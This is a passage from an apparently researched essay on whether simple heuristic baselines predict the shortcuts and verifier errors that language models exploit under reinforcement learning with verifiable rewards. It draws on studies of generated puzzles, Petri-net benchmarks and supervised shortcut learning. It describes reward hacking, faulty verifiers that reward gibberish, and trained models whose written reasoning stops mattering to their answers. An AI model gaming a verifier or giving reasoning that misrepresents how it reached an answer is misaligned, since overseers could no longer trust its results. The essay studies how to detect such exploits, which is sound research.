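# Whether cheap heuristic baselines predict what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards exploits

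## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The program marks each of the model's attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics, code and logic, and many now also generate the problems by program. A generated problem may have a shortcut to the right answer that skips the reasoning its designer intended, so designers often look for shortcuts first by trying a few simple rules or a small classifier on the task. It is far from clear that a language model in training will take the same shortcuts.

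In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) generated 2,000 puzzles in which the solver has to find the longest strictly increasing subsequence in a table of numbered rows, each holding a value. This is the largest set of rows whose values rise from top to bottom, and rows may be skipped. In their printed example, the values are 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, and the answer is 3, for the last three rows. Dynamic programming solves every such puzzle by building the answer for the whole list from the answers for its shorter beginnings. A simpler rule considers only the longest unbroken stretch of rising values, and it also gives 3 for this list.

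The lazy rule fails on 335, 797, 452, 606, where the longest unbroken increasing stretch has two numbers but skipping 797 gives three. It does rather well on short lists. For five different numbers, it gives the right length in 84 of the 120 possible orders, or 70%. (Alam and Rastogi kept only lists with a single longest subsequence, so the share in their data will differ.) The rule does worse on longer lists because they leave more room for skipping.

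Suppose a language model trains on thousands of these puzzles and gets a reward whenever its number is right. It might learn the dynamic program, the rule about unbroken stretches, or something nobody thought of. The question is whether a designer who had measured the rule's 70% score beforehand could have predicted which.

### How RLVR works

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, reduces RLVR on school arithmetic to three ingredients: a question, an answer the model works toward, and a program that judges the answer. The policy is the language model in training, treated as a distribution over responses, so the same prompt can produce a different response each time. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training. The verifier is the program, or sometimes a second model, that turns a response into a reward.

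Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this training. In Alam and Rastogi's runs, each update of the model used 256 prompts and sampled eight rollouts for each. The verifier scored every rollout, and GRPO compared each score with the average for the eight rollouts from the same prompt. The difference, usually rescaled, is the rollout's advantage. The update then made rollouts that scored above their group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The model learns only from its own rollouts and never sees a worked solution.

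Two consequences matter later. First, if all eight rollouts earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *What Broke & Why* reports a run on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, whose first version cut off every rollout before it finished. Every attempt failed, and the model began to learn only once responses had room to finish. Second, training cannot strengthen a behaviour that never occurs. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on generated problems about conflicting arguments, and its success rate on held-out problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. But on one type of problem, the verifier rewarded only 1 of 2,480 sampled answers during training, and the model solved none of the test problems of that type before or after training.

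That was a single training run, but it suggests the main reason to doubt that heuristic baselines predict much. A classifier with access to the labels can learn any regularity that its features express. A policy has to produce a behaviour before training can reinforce it, so a lot may depend on the policy's propensity, which is how often it produces that behaviour before training starts. From the first step, training can reinforce a mediocre rule that the policy often follows over an accurate one that it never follows.

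### Generated tasks and why they have regularities

A procedurally generated task is a program that draws random parameters, builds a problem from them and works out the answer. The best-known collection is probably *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025), a library of over 100 generators, each with its own verifier, in areas from algebra and graph theory to logic and games. Some parameters set the difficulty (such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of the words), others the structure of the problem, and others only its presentation. The supply of fresh problems is practically unlimited, so a model cannot rely on memorised answers. The library is also useful for training. After GRPO on its mathematical tasks, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, an established benchmark, but only from 76.2% to 76.7% on the easier GSM8K.

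Fresh problems still come from the same generator, which produces some layouts and answers more often than others. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argued that careful design cannot remove all such regularities from logic puzzles. Their puzzles list facts and if-then rules and ask whether a given statement follows. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable, but never the reverse, so the answer is more likely to be "true" in puzzles with more rules. In one of their samples, "true" was clearly the more likely answer for any puzzle with more than 40 rules. This pattern results from how logical entailment works, not from careless sampling. Zhang and colleagues balanced their data on the number of rules over most of its range, but they considered it infeasible to remove all such statistics at once because there are potentially countless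 others. If they are right, a designer can only ask how strong the regularities are and whether a policy will use them.

Stojanovski and colleagues aim for tasks with large solution spaces, partly to discourage reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing the task as intended. A large solution space makes blind guessing very unlikely to succeed, but it does much less against a rule like the one about unbroken stretches, which computes a plausible number from the puzzle itself. Some tasks in the library have only two possible answers.

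### Kinds of heuristic baseline

A heuristic baseline is a solver that uses little compute and does none of the reasoning the problem is meant to require. Common baselines differ mainly in how much of the problem they use.

The simplest baseline ignores the problem and always gives the same answer, usually the most frequent one. It can reveal only a skewed distribution of answers, but that skew can be a serious flaw. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives results for several constant answers on multiple-choice tests. On one test set, always choosing the same label, whichever letter it appeared under, scored 82.3%, while always choosing the same letter scored about 50% because the order of the options changed from row to row. On another set, where chance was 20%, the best constant label reached only 27%. A designer who tried only constant letters would have accepted both sets and missed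 the skew in the first.

A greedy rule works on the full problem but takes whatever looks best at each step and never goes back. The rule about unbroken stretches is similar. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) uses a greedy solver to sort optimization problems by difficulty. A problem is trivial if the greedy result is within 1% of the best solver's, and hard if it is 10% or more behind. But a greedy rule can also be the right method. In Alam and Rastogi's second puzzle, the goal is to find the largest set of activities that do not overlap in time. Repeatedly taking the activity that finishes earliest gives the optimum, so a greedy baseline that scores 100% on that task has solved it.

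A classifier on surface statistics uses labelled examples to learn weights for the features its designer computes. It can find a combination of cues that nobody had described, but not a cue that its features don't capture. In *Reasoning Core*, a collection of 50 generators, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) recommend baselines based on the frequency of each answer and on the prompt's words, length and formatting. If any baseline does substantially better than chance, they advise rebalancing the answers, removing the cue or dropping that variant of the task.

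Another test gives the solver only part of the input, such as the answer options without the question, or the question without the table it refers to. Whatever the solver still gets right must come from that part. The solver can be a large model, so this test may catch cues too subtle for a list of counts, but it misses any shortcut that needs both parts.

The last baseline is the model's own guess, made without written reasoning. The model sees the whole problem and can draw on everything it learned in earlier training. This baseline is also the closest to what we want to predict, since the guessing model can be the same policy that is about to be trained. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a scoring guide that rates a task as moderately vulnerable once guessing, either blind or helped by surface features, passes it about 10% of the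 time. The guide gives its worst score only to tasks where the transcripts also show a model guessing its way to the answer. Most baselines can show only that a shortcut exists, not that a model uses it.

### A worked example: PetriBench

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the more careful checks of this sort. Its benchmark consists of questions about Petri nets, which are diagrams made up of "places" that hold tokens and "transitions" between them. When a transition fires, it takes tokens from some places and puts tokens into others. Four of the six question types have a yes-or-no answer, and the other two have a whole number.

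For every net Koussios and colleagues computed ten quantities that anyone could read off the page:

- the numbers of places, transitions, arcs and initial tokens;
- how many places start with tokens and how many without;
- the smallest and largest number of tokens in any place at the start;
- the numbers of arcs that carry one token and of arcs that carry two.

For the numerical questions, they added the constants in the question itself, such as the permitted number of firings. They then fitted a separate linear model for each question type, using logistic regression for yes-or-no answers and ridge regression for the rest, with the ridge predictions rounded to the nearest whole number. They measured accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, testing each model only on the fifth of the data left out when fitting it. The table gives the difference between this accuracy and that of the corresponding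 trivial baseline.

| Question | Answer | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Do token counts stay below some limit forever? (boundedness) | yes/no | −3.83 |
| Can the net reach a state where nothing can fire? (deadlock) | yes/no | −4.83 |
| Is this transition unable ever to fire? (L0 liveness) | yes/no | +4.00 |
| Can this transition always fire again eventually? (L4 liveness) | yes/no | +2.50 |
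| How many states can the net reach within a given number of firings? | number | +0.08 |
| What is the fewest firings that bring a place up to a given count? | number | +1.08 |

All six results lie within about five points of the baseline, and two are below it. The benchmark has 600 questions of each yes-or-no type, split evenly between the two answers, so chance would move a score by about two points either way. The four-point gain on L0 liveness amounts to 24 questions and might reflect a faint real cue, but the losses on boundedness and deadlock are about as large, and no one would treat those as meaningful.

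The numerical rows are weaker evidence than they look. A rounded regression prediction counts as correct only if it matches the answer exactly, so a feature that predicts the answer to within two or three could still leave accuracy near zero. A linear model on counts would also miss any shortcut that depends on how the net is connected, just as counting the rows of a number table would not reveal the rule about unbroken stretches. Koussios and colleagues claim only that basic statistics of size, tokens and arcs do not reveal the answers, which seems right.

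They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a quarter of the benchmark. With its internal reasoning switched off and no instruction to think step by step, it scored 24.2%, against roughly 25% for random guessing. With the same prompt and medium reasoning effort, it scored 56.1%. Two quite different baselines therefore indicate that PetriBench has no easy shortcut. But Koussios and colleagues trained no policy on it, so it remains untested whether a model would find such a shortcut after thousands of GRPO updates on these nets.

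### Task shortcuts and verifier errors

Everything so far concerns task shortcuts, which are surface regularities that yield correct answers without the intended reasoning. When the rule about unbroken stretches gives 3 and the answer is 3, the verifier correctly rewards the response. A verifier error is a fault in the check itself, which then rewards wrong responses or rejects right ones. Below, "exploit" means to gain reward through either a task shortcut or a verifier error.

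Sileo and colleagues confirmed material defects in 13 of 105 tasks in Reasoning Gym. In one of them, the model must say whether a pattern in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, will halt. The scorer converts both the stored answer and the model's answer to truth values, and Python converts any nonempty text to "true". Both the wrong label and gibberish therefore earn full credit.

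Fixing a shortcut requires changing the generator, while fixing a scoring error requires changing the scorer. A policy that relies on a shortcut gives right answers until the regularity disappears, but a policy that relies on a faulty check may be wrong from the start and still get a perfect training score.

Greedy rules and classifiers mostly find shortcuts. They produce well-formed answers, and designers usually compare these with the stored labels without running the scorer, so they don't notice if the scorer accepts gibberish. Audits of the scorer, which feed it wrong, malformed or deliberately misleading responses, mostly find errors. There are exceptions. Reasoning Gym's syllogism task labels a whole class of invalid arguments as valid, and a classifier fitted to those labels would learn the mistake. In the Game of Life task, a constant "True" earns 100% from the scorer but matches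 the labels only as often as "True" occurs among them, so running it through the scorer would have exposed the fault at once. Checking every baseline against both the labels and the scorer takes almost no extra effort.

### What "predict" can mean

A designer who says that a baseline predicted what a policy would exploit could mean any of five things, and evidence for one may not support another.

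1. *That the policy will exploit something.* A rule that scores 70% is a warning that reward is available without the intended reasoning, by whatever route. This is the least demanding claim and an easy one to get right by accident. If nearly every trained policy exploits something, a baseline that always raises the alarm will have a fine record. A fair test needs tasks on which the baselines found nothing, too.

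2. *Which shortcut it will exploit.* Several may be open at once. In the number puzzle a policy could look for unbroken stretches, or give the most common length every time, or start at the top row and take each larger value it meets. Baselines attach an accuracy to each of these, and the natural guess is that the most accurate one wins. Propensity is the obvious reason why it might not.

3. *On which problems.* A policy that follows the rule about unbroken stretches should answer 2 for the list 335, 797, 452, 606, and be wrong. Overall accuracy cannot show this, because two solvers that both score 70% may fail on different lists. One has to compare answers problem by problem, with a measure of agreement that allows for coincidence.

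4. *In what order.* Early in training a policy might settle on the most common answer, then abandon it for a rule that earns more. A ranking of shortcuts by accuracy could describe where the policy ends up and still get the sequence wrong, or the reverse.

5. *When.* The onset of exploitation is the training step at which it passes a stated threshold, for instance half of all rollouts. To forecast it, a designer would need to know the learning rate, the number of rollouts in a group and how often the untrained policy already tries the shortcut, and a rule or classifier run on the task alone supplies none of these.

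## How to test whether a policy follows a baseline's rule

A policy can match a rule's accuracy while failing on different problems, so equal accuracy does not show that the policy follows the rule.

*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of both methods. An access-control program allows or blocks a request described by ten facts, and the solver has to name a set of facts that forces the decision and includes no unnecessary ones. The solver can't see the program. It has 30 turns, and in each it can either run the program on an altered request or ask whether a certain set of facts is enough. A simple heuristic, which changes one fact at a time and names those that flip the decision, solved 33 of 64 cases. After reinforcement learning, a small language model solved 36, a statistically indistinguishable result. But the heuristic used an average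 of 28 turns to run altered requests and never asked about a set, while the model used all 30 to ask about sets. Their mistakes also differed. Every wrong answer from the heuristic left out a necessary fact, while 11 of the model's 28 wrong answers included all the necessary facts plus some unnecessary ones.

Most tasks produce no such log of queries. The verifier receives only an answer, so anyone who wants to know the policy's method has to infer it.

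### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious first step is to compare the two solvers instance by instance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, did this for people and image-recognition networks, using a measure they called error consistency. For each instance, they recorded only whether each solver was right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of instances on which both are right or both are wrong. Some agreement is bound to occur by chance: if two solvers with accuracies p and q succeed independently, they agree on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare human raters, corrects for this:

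κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In one experiment, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system had a kappa of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with a standard network. The kappa between people was 0.331.

Now take a task with two possible answers, a rule that is right 70% of the time and a policy that is right 80% of the time. They give the same answer on 85% of instances. For 1,000 instances, these figures fix the whole table:

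| | Policy right | Policy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule right | 675 | 25 | 700 |
| Rule wrong | 125 | 175 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, so kappa is 0.23 / 0.38, or about 0.61. The policy is right on 96% of the instances where the rule is right and on 42% of those where the rule is wrong. If the policy's correctness were independent of the rule's, both figures would be 80%.

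A kappa of 0.61 is harder to interpret. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa cannot reach 1 when the two accuracies differ. Here agreement cannot exceed 90%, so kappa cannot exceed 0.74. They also offer a more intuitive interpretation, in which one solver copies the other on some instances and answers independently on the rest. By their formula, our table is consistent with a policy that copies the rule on 55% of instances and answers the rest with 92% accuracy.

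Klein and colleagues also warn that the 95% confidence interval for kappa can be about 0.2 wide, even with 400 instances. They add that kappa is zero whenever one solver is always right, whatever the other does, so the measure is useless for a policy that solves every test instance.

A high kappa may also mean only that the same instances are hard for both the rule and the policy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) makes this explicit by rewriting kappa as a rescaled covariance between a model's successes and people's success rates on the same items. Suppose 34% of our instances are hard. On these, the rule is right 12.5% of the time and the policy 42% of the time, independently of each other, and both are always right on the rest. The expected count in each cell is then within three instances of the table above, even though the policy never uses the rule.

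With two options, a policy that merely guessed on hard instances would get half of them right, so 42% suggests that something other than difficulty is pulling it towards the wrong answer. But that could be a rule other than the baseline's. Suppose the number puzzle asked whether the longest increasing subsequence has more than three numbers. The rule about unbroken stretches can underestimate the length but never overestimate it, and so can the rule of starting at the top row and taking each larger value. Both rules would therefore go wrong only by answering "no", often on the same long lists.

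Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Their example is quicksort and mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always give the same output but work quite differently.

### Instances on which the methods disagree

A better test uses instances chosen so that each candidate method gives a different answer. In the number puzzle, a single list can separate four of them:

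950, 120, 800, 300, 700, 450, 600

The correct answer is 4, for 120, 300, 450 and 600. The longest unbroken rising stretch has 2 numbers. Starting at the top of the list and taking each larger value gives 1, because nothing exceeds 950. A policy that always answers 3 gives a third wrong answer. A designer can collect such instances by generating random lists and keeping those on which the methods disagree. Kappa computed only on whether answers are right or wrong would lose most of this information, because it treats 1, 2 and 3 alike.

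*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) partly tests this on three classic optimization problems: packing a knapsack, colouring a graph and planning a salesman's route. On random instances, greedy heuristics beat language models that reasoned step by step on the knapsack problem and matched them on the route problem. The models did much worse on a second dataset, which keeps only instances that those heuristics fail to solve optimally, though their accuracy did not fall to zero. The paper takes this as further evidence that the models mainly follow a greedy strategy. That may be right, but instances that defeat a greedy heuristic are probably harder for other methods too. For graph colouring, the filter removed almost all graphs with four or five nodes. Checking whether the models' wrong solutions were the greedy ones would be a better test. The models were also prompted rather than trained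 on these tasks, so the result concerns behaviour that was already present without such training.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning may not follow a greedy baseline's rule, and in *Beyond Inference-Time Search* the baseline would have been a poor guide to what the policy had learned. On the hard instances, the baseline typically fell more than 30% short of the best solver. The untrained model's results varied wildly on those instances, while the trained policy's stayed in a narrow range.

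Conflict instances need a comparison group matched for difficulty. Each list on which the rule fails should have a counterpart with the same length and correct answer on which the rule succeeds. If the policy does equally well on both groups, it probably does not rely on the rule.

### Data without the regularity

A designer can also change the generator to remove the regularity the rule relies on, while keeping the instances equally difficult, and then measure how far the policy's accuracy falls. This requires new data, because discarding old instances only reweights the existing results. In the two-option example, keeping all 300 of the rule's failures and a random 300 of its successes lowers the rule's accuracy to 50% and the policy's to about 69%, the average of the policy's 96% accuracy on the rule's successes and 42% on the rule's failures. That drop would occur whether the policy copies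 the rule or merely finds the same instances hard.

Testing whether a policy follows a baseline's rule is easiest when the experimenters planted the regularity themselves. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on hard mathematics questions whose index number was also the answer. Reward rose higher than it did with clean training data, but the models failed when the number was removed or made misleading. The researchers count a response as a shortcut if it is right with the number and wrong without it, so they can test each question separately.

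Natural regularities are rarely so easy to remove, and new data may be harder for unrelated reasons. A solver that does not depend on the regularity can be used to check for this. Arunkumar and colleagues did something similar with a model trained on 2,000 demonstrations of an exact algorithm, without reinforcement learning. It solved 92% of cases for the program it had trained on, but only 48% for three unfamiliar programs. Claude Haiku 4.5, with no training on the task, solved all 47 of the unfamiliar cases, so those cases were not too difficult. The imitation-trained model had apparently learned a schedule suited to ten facts, and it still asked roughly ten questions when a request had only three facts.

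*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) uses a similar method, *isomorphic perturbation testing*, which rewrites a logic problem in an equivalent form and checks whether the model's solution still holds.

### Whether the written reasoning matters

A policy that has found a shortcut may still write several paragraphs of reasoning before its answer. If the answer does not depend on that reasoning, the policy is at least not solving the problem the way it describes.

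Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym. For each task they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 20,000 examples, rewarding only the final answer. They then measured two things:

- *Causal importance.* They cut the reasoning off after each token, forced the model to answer and noted the probability it gave to its eventual answer. The score is the average distance between these probabilities and the one after the full reasoning (measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence). It is zero if the model was as sure of its answer before reasoning as after it.
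- *Sufficiency.* A second model, GPT-4o mini, read the reasoning with the final answer deleted and tried to work out that answer, once with the question in view and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts agree.

Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its prompt.

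Yu and colleagues then trained the model again with instructions to answer directly. The version with reasoning was about 5 points less accurate on average on tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. This seems to me the most convincing part of the study because it doesn't require either score to be a perfect measure.

The starting policy also mattered. Tasks with low scores before training tended to have low scores afterwards, with rank correlations of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and showed the model up to 512 worked explanations by a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Accuracy after training then reached roughly 50–63%, compared with about 30% without the explanations. A baseline run on the task alone could not have shown that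 the model was able to learn a better method than the one it first learned. The result is expected if training can reinforce only what the policy already produces.

None of this identifies the shortcut, because a policy may do a short calculation correctly without writing it down, or may write a shortcut out in full. For example, a policy that listed every unbroken stretch and reported the longest would be using a shortcut, but its reasoning would still be both causally important and sufficient.

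The same limit applies to the detector that Zhang, Liu and colleagues built. They stop the model after each step of its reasoning, prompt it for an answer and measure how concentrated its probabilities are on a few next tokens. They treat high confidence from the start as a sign of what they call premature answer commitment. Besides the index-number hint, they trained models with a faulty verifier that accepted any multiple of 5. They scored the detector by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen shortcut response above a randomly chosen faithful one, where 50% is guessing. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, it scored 87% with the hint and over 90% with the faulty verifier. On code, it scored about 77% for both kinds of shortcut.

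Measuring the model's confidence in the *correct* answer worked even better for the hint, at 95%, but scored 10% with the faulty verifier, far worse than guessing. The model commits early in both cases, but to the right answer when it uses the hint, which is a task shortcut, and to a wrong one when the verifier rewards wrong answers. A detector built for one type of exploit can therefore do worse than guessing on the other.

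In both settings, the shortcut makes an answer available before any reasoning begins. A rule that takes several steps to apply might instead raise the policy's confidence gradually, as solving the problem would.

### What a direct comparison would need

No published study appears to have trained a policy by RLVR on generated tasks and compared its answers, instance by instance, with those of greedy rules and classifiers run on the same tasks. Alam and Rastogi came closest. They fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the policy's answer from features of the list, including the longest unbroken stretch and the results of several greedy rules. On held-out lists, the forest explained 74% to 87% of the variance in the trained policies' answers, depending on the reward, and none of the variance in the untrained model's.

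Training had clearly turned erratic answers into ones that depended consistently on the list. But correct answers do too, and some of the features approximate them closely, so the forest might have been at least as good at predicting a policy that solved every puzzle properly. Alam and Rastogi give no agreement figures for individual rules and did not test on lists where the rules conflict.

A direct comparison would start with several generated tasks, including some on which no baseline beats chance. Before training, the experimenters would record every baseline's answer to every test instance. They would then train the same starting model on two versions of each task, one with the regularity and one without, using several random seeds. The policy trained without the regularity would serve as a control, which kappa does not provide. That policy got no extra reward for following the rule,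 so its agreement with the rule reflects tendencies the starting model already had and instances that are easy or hard for both the policy and the baseline. Any extra agreement in the other policy is probably due to the regularity.

The test would give both policies the same matched conflict instances at several points during training. The main result would be how often each policy gives the wrong answer that each rule produces, and how often its wrong answers match no rule. If a large share of the wrong answers matched no rule, that would mean the baselines did not capture what the policy was doing.

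The experimenters would also need to know the highest agreement they could expect. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) used kappa to measure how well people's choices agreed with those of simple baselines and of other people. All the values were 0.40 or lower, so 0.35 would have been relatively high for a baseline. For a policy, the natural comparison is its agreement with a copy trained from a different seed.

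None of this requires a large laboratory. Arunkumar and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on free cloud hardware, where 25 updates took about three hours, though a proper comparison would need many such runs.

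## Supervised experiments on which shortcut a network learns

Researchers have mostly studied shortcut learning in supervised classification, where every training example has a correct label. Propensity therefore matters much less than in RLVR, so these experiments are a fairly easy test for heuristic baselines. A baseline that fails to predict which of two features a supervised network will use is unlikely to do better at predicting what an RLVR policy will exploit.

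### Simple features first

Simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions before complicated ones or instead of them, is a reason to expect networks to learn the same shortcuts that heuristic baselines find. The baselines are simple by design, so a network should learn early in training whatever shortcuts they find.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on data with a planted shortcut. The data came from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 30% of the training pairs, they added a digit representing one of the three labels to the second sentence. They varied how often the digit matched the correct label, from 60% to 90%. Within 10,000 steps, BERT's accuracy rose to 100%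 on test pairs with the right digit and fell almost to zero on pairs with a wrong one.

Some evidence also suggests that baselines predict the order in which networks learn examples. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha et al., 2021) cites a 2019 finding by Mangalam and Prabhu that deep networks first learn the examples that shallow models get right, then the others.

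But several shortcuts may be equally accurate. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of them predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images in which these cues conflicted. Three quite different types of network relied overwhelmingly on colour, and two of them ignored the other cues. Without the colour cue, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces, all three types relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these cues fully explained the networks' accuracy, so the networks were probably also using an unlabelled cue.

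The networks' order of preference among the cues hardly changed between architectures or between ten random initialisations, so it should be predictable. But a baseline for each cue would have scored 100%, so the scores could not have predicted the order. Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a rule. Many more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

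### Predictivity and availability

A network may even use the less accurate of two features. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain this by separating predictivity, which is how often a feature agrees with the correct label, from availability, which is how easily the network can extract and use it. They generated data in which they could set each independently:

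1. Draw a label *y*, either +1 or −1.
2. Draw two hidden numbers, a "shortcut" *z*ₛ and a "core" feature *z*꜀, from normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means *y*μₛ and *y*μ꜀. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6. The sign of each number is a guess at the label, and its predictivity is the probability that this guess is right. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a mean of 1.04 gives 85%.
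3. Multiply each number by an amplification factor α, spread it over 100 input values along a random direction *w*, and add the results: *x* = αₛ*w*ₛ*z*ₛ + α꜀*w*꜀*z*꜀.

The network sees only *x*. Raising αₛ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without making it any more accurate.

After training on 3,200 examples, Hermann and colleagues recorded the network's decisions at 900 points spread evenly over the possible values of the two hidden numbers. They measured how closely the decisions followed the sign of the shortcut and subtracted how closely they followed the sign of the core feature. The resulting "reliance" runs from −1 for a network that uses only the core feature to +1 for one that uses only the shortcut. Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so they compared the two:

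shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

When the core feature alone predicts the label with 90% accuracy and the shortcut alone with 85%, the optimal classifier weights the core feature about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut. Its accuracy is 90.7%, only 0.7 percentage points higher than with the core feature alone. A designer who ran a separate baseline on each feature would measure 90% and 85% and expect the network to rely mainly on the core feature.

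That expectation fails once the shortcut is available enough. When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. A shortcut that was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature produced a clear bias, which grew as the researchers added layers. Networks with linear units showed relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create it.

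Hermann and colleagues also derived this contrast mathematically for very wide two-layer networks. They asked how sensitive the network's predictions are to a small change in each feature's amplification. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, the difference between them has the same sign as

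αₛ²μₛ² − α꜀²μ꜀²

The network is therefore biased towards whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and mean. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 85% and the core feature 90%, the bias is towards the shortcut once its amplification is more than about 24% higher than the core feature's. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative, so the derivation is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

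A linear baseline may therefore rank shortcuts differently from a deep network, even if both receive the same inputs. In practice, their inputs differ too. The regressions on PetriBench started from ready-made counts of places, arcs and tokens, whereas a language model has to extract those counts from text. A baseline given ready-made counts measures predictivity but not availability.

The effect also occurs with photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network to classify birds photographed against land or water. The bird indicated the label 99% of the time, yet the network relied on the background far more than an optimal classifier would. Removing patches of the background, or removing the background's colour, made the network more accurate on birds against backgrounds that suggested the wrong label.

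### The amount of data and the architecture

The feature a network relies on can also change as the training set grows. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The description consists of the rule itself and the corrections needed wherever the rule predicts a label badly:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + *N* × average bits to correct each example

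Here *N* is the number of training examples. A simple, inaccurate rule takes the fewest total bits when *N* is small, but a complicated, accurate rule takes fewer once *N* is large enough. For example, a rule that takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.3 bits per example takes fewer total bits beyond 3,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The colour of the digit was a simple but unreliable cue. In one set of experiments, the networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on the digit's shape when data were plentiful. In another, the images carried watermarks that predicted the label better than shape did but took many examples to learn. The networks used shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks as the data grew. Across all configurations, the predicted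 and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

This result is striking, but the prediction requires considerable computation. To estimate the cost of each rule, the researchers trained networks on data in which only the relevant feature still predicted the label, so they had to know every candidate feature beforehand. The theory also treats features as alternatives, while the trained networks moved gradually from one to the next.

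If the account is right, ranking shortcuts by accuracy works best when data are unlimited, as they practically are for a procedurally generated task. But this assumes that training finds the rule the account predicts, and a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, may not find it. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared small transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are fully connected networks. Each feature was a parity, meaning that the label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits in a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make a parity less available, and random errors in the labels make it less predictive.

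With 8,000 examples and 10,000 updates, the MLP and the transformer both reliably learned parities on 16-bit strings. With ten times as many examples, the MLP learned parities on 22-bit strings, but the transformer got worse. When every batch contained new examples, the transformer failed on strings longer than 10 bits. Training for more updates on larger datasets largely reversed the decline, so the extra variety had mainly slowed the transformer's learning.

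Paren also combined five short parities, each right 60% of the time, with one that was always right. When the perfect parity was long, neither architecture learned to use it from 8,000 examples. Unlimited new examples helped the MLP, but the transformer often did worse with them. In general, the transformer did better with unreliable features and the MLP with complicated ones. An MLP baseline could therefore miss a noisy shortcut that a transformer would learn, or find a complicated one that the transformer wouldn't. The comparison is confounded because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings. Both models also started from random weights rather than pretrained ones.

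### Measuring availability in advance

We can measure how available a feature is in a pretrained model before training on the task begins. Researchers had long used probes, which are classifiers trained to read a feature off a network's internal representations. But a probe's accuracy alone does not show whether it learned the feature from a few examples or needed many. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) introduced a measure that does. Suppose we want to send someone the labels for a set of inputs they already have. We train a classifier on the first batch of labels, use its predictions to compress the next batch, retrain it on both, and continue. The total number of bits sent is the description length. It is small for a feature the classifier learns quickly, because the later labels take almost no bits to send.

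Lovering and colleagues used this to predict which of two features a model would adopt. Their target feature always determines the label. The shortcut usually occurs together with the target, but some training examples contain the shortcut alone and so count as evidence against it. Their predictor combines two quantities:

- *relative extractability*, the shortcut's description length divided by the target's, which is high when the target is comparatively easy to extract;
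- *the shortcut-only rate*, the share of training examples that contain the shortcut without the target.

They began with a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, which had a description length of about 400 bits. The targets varied enormously:

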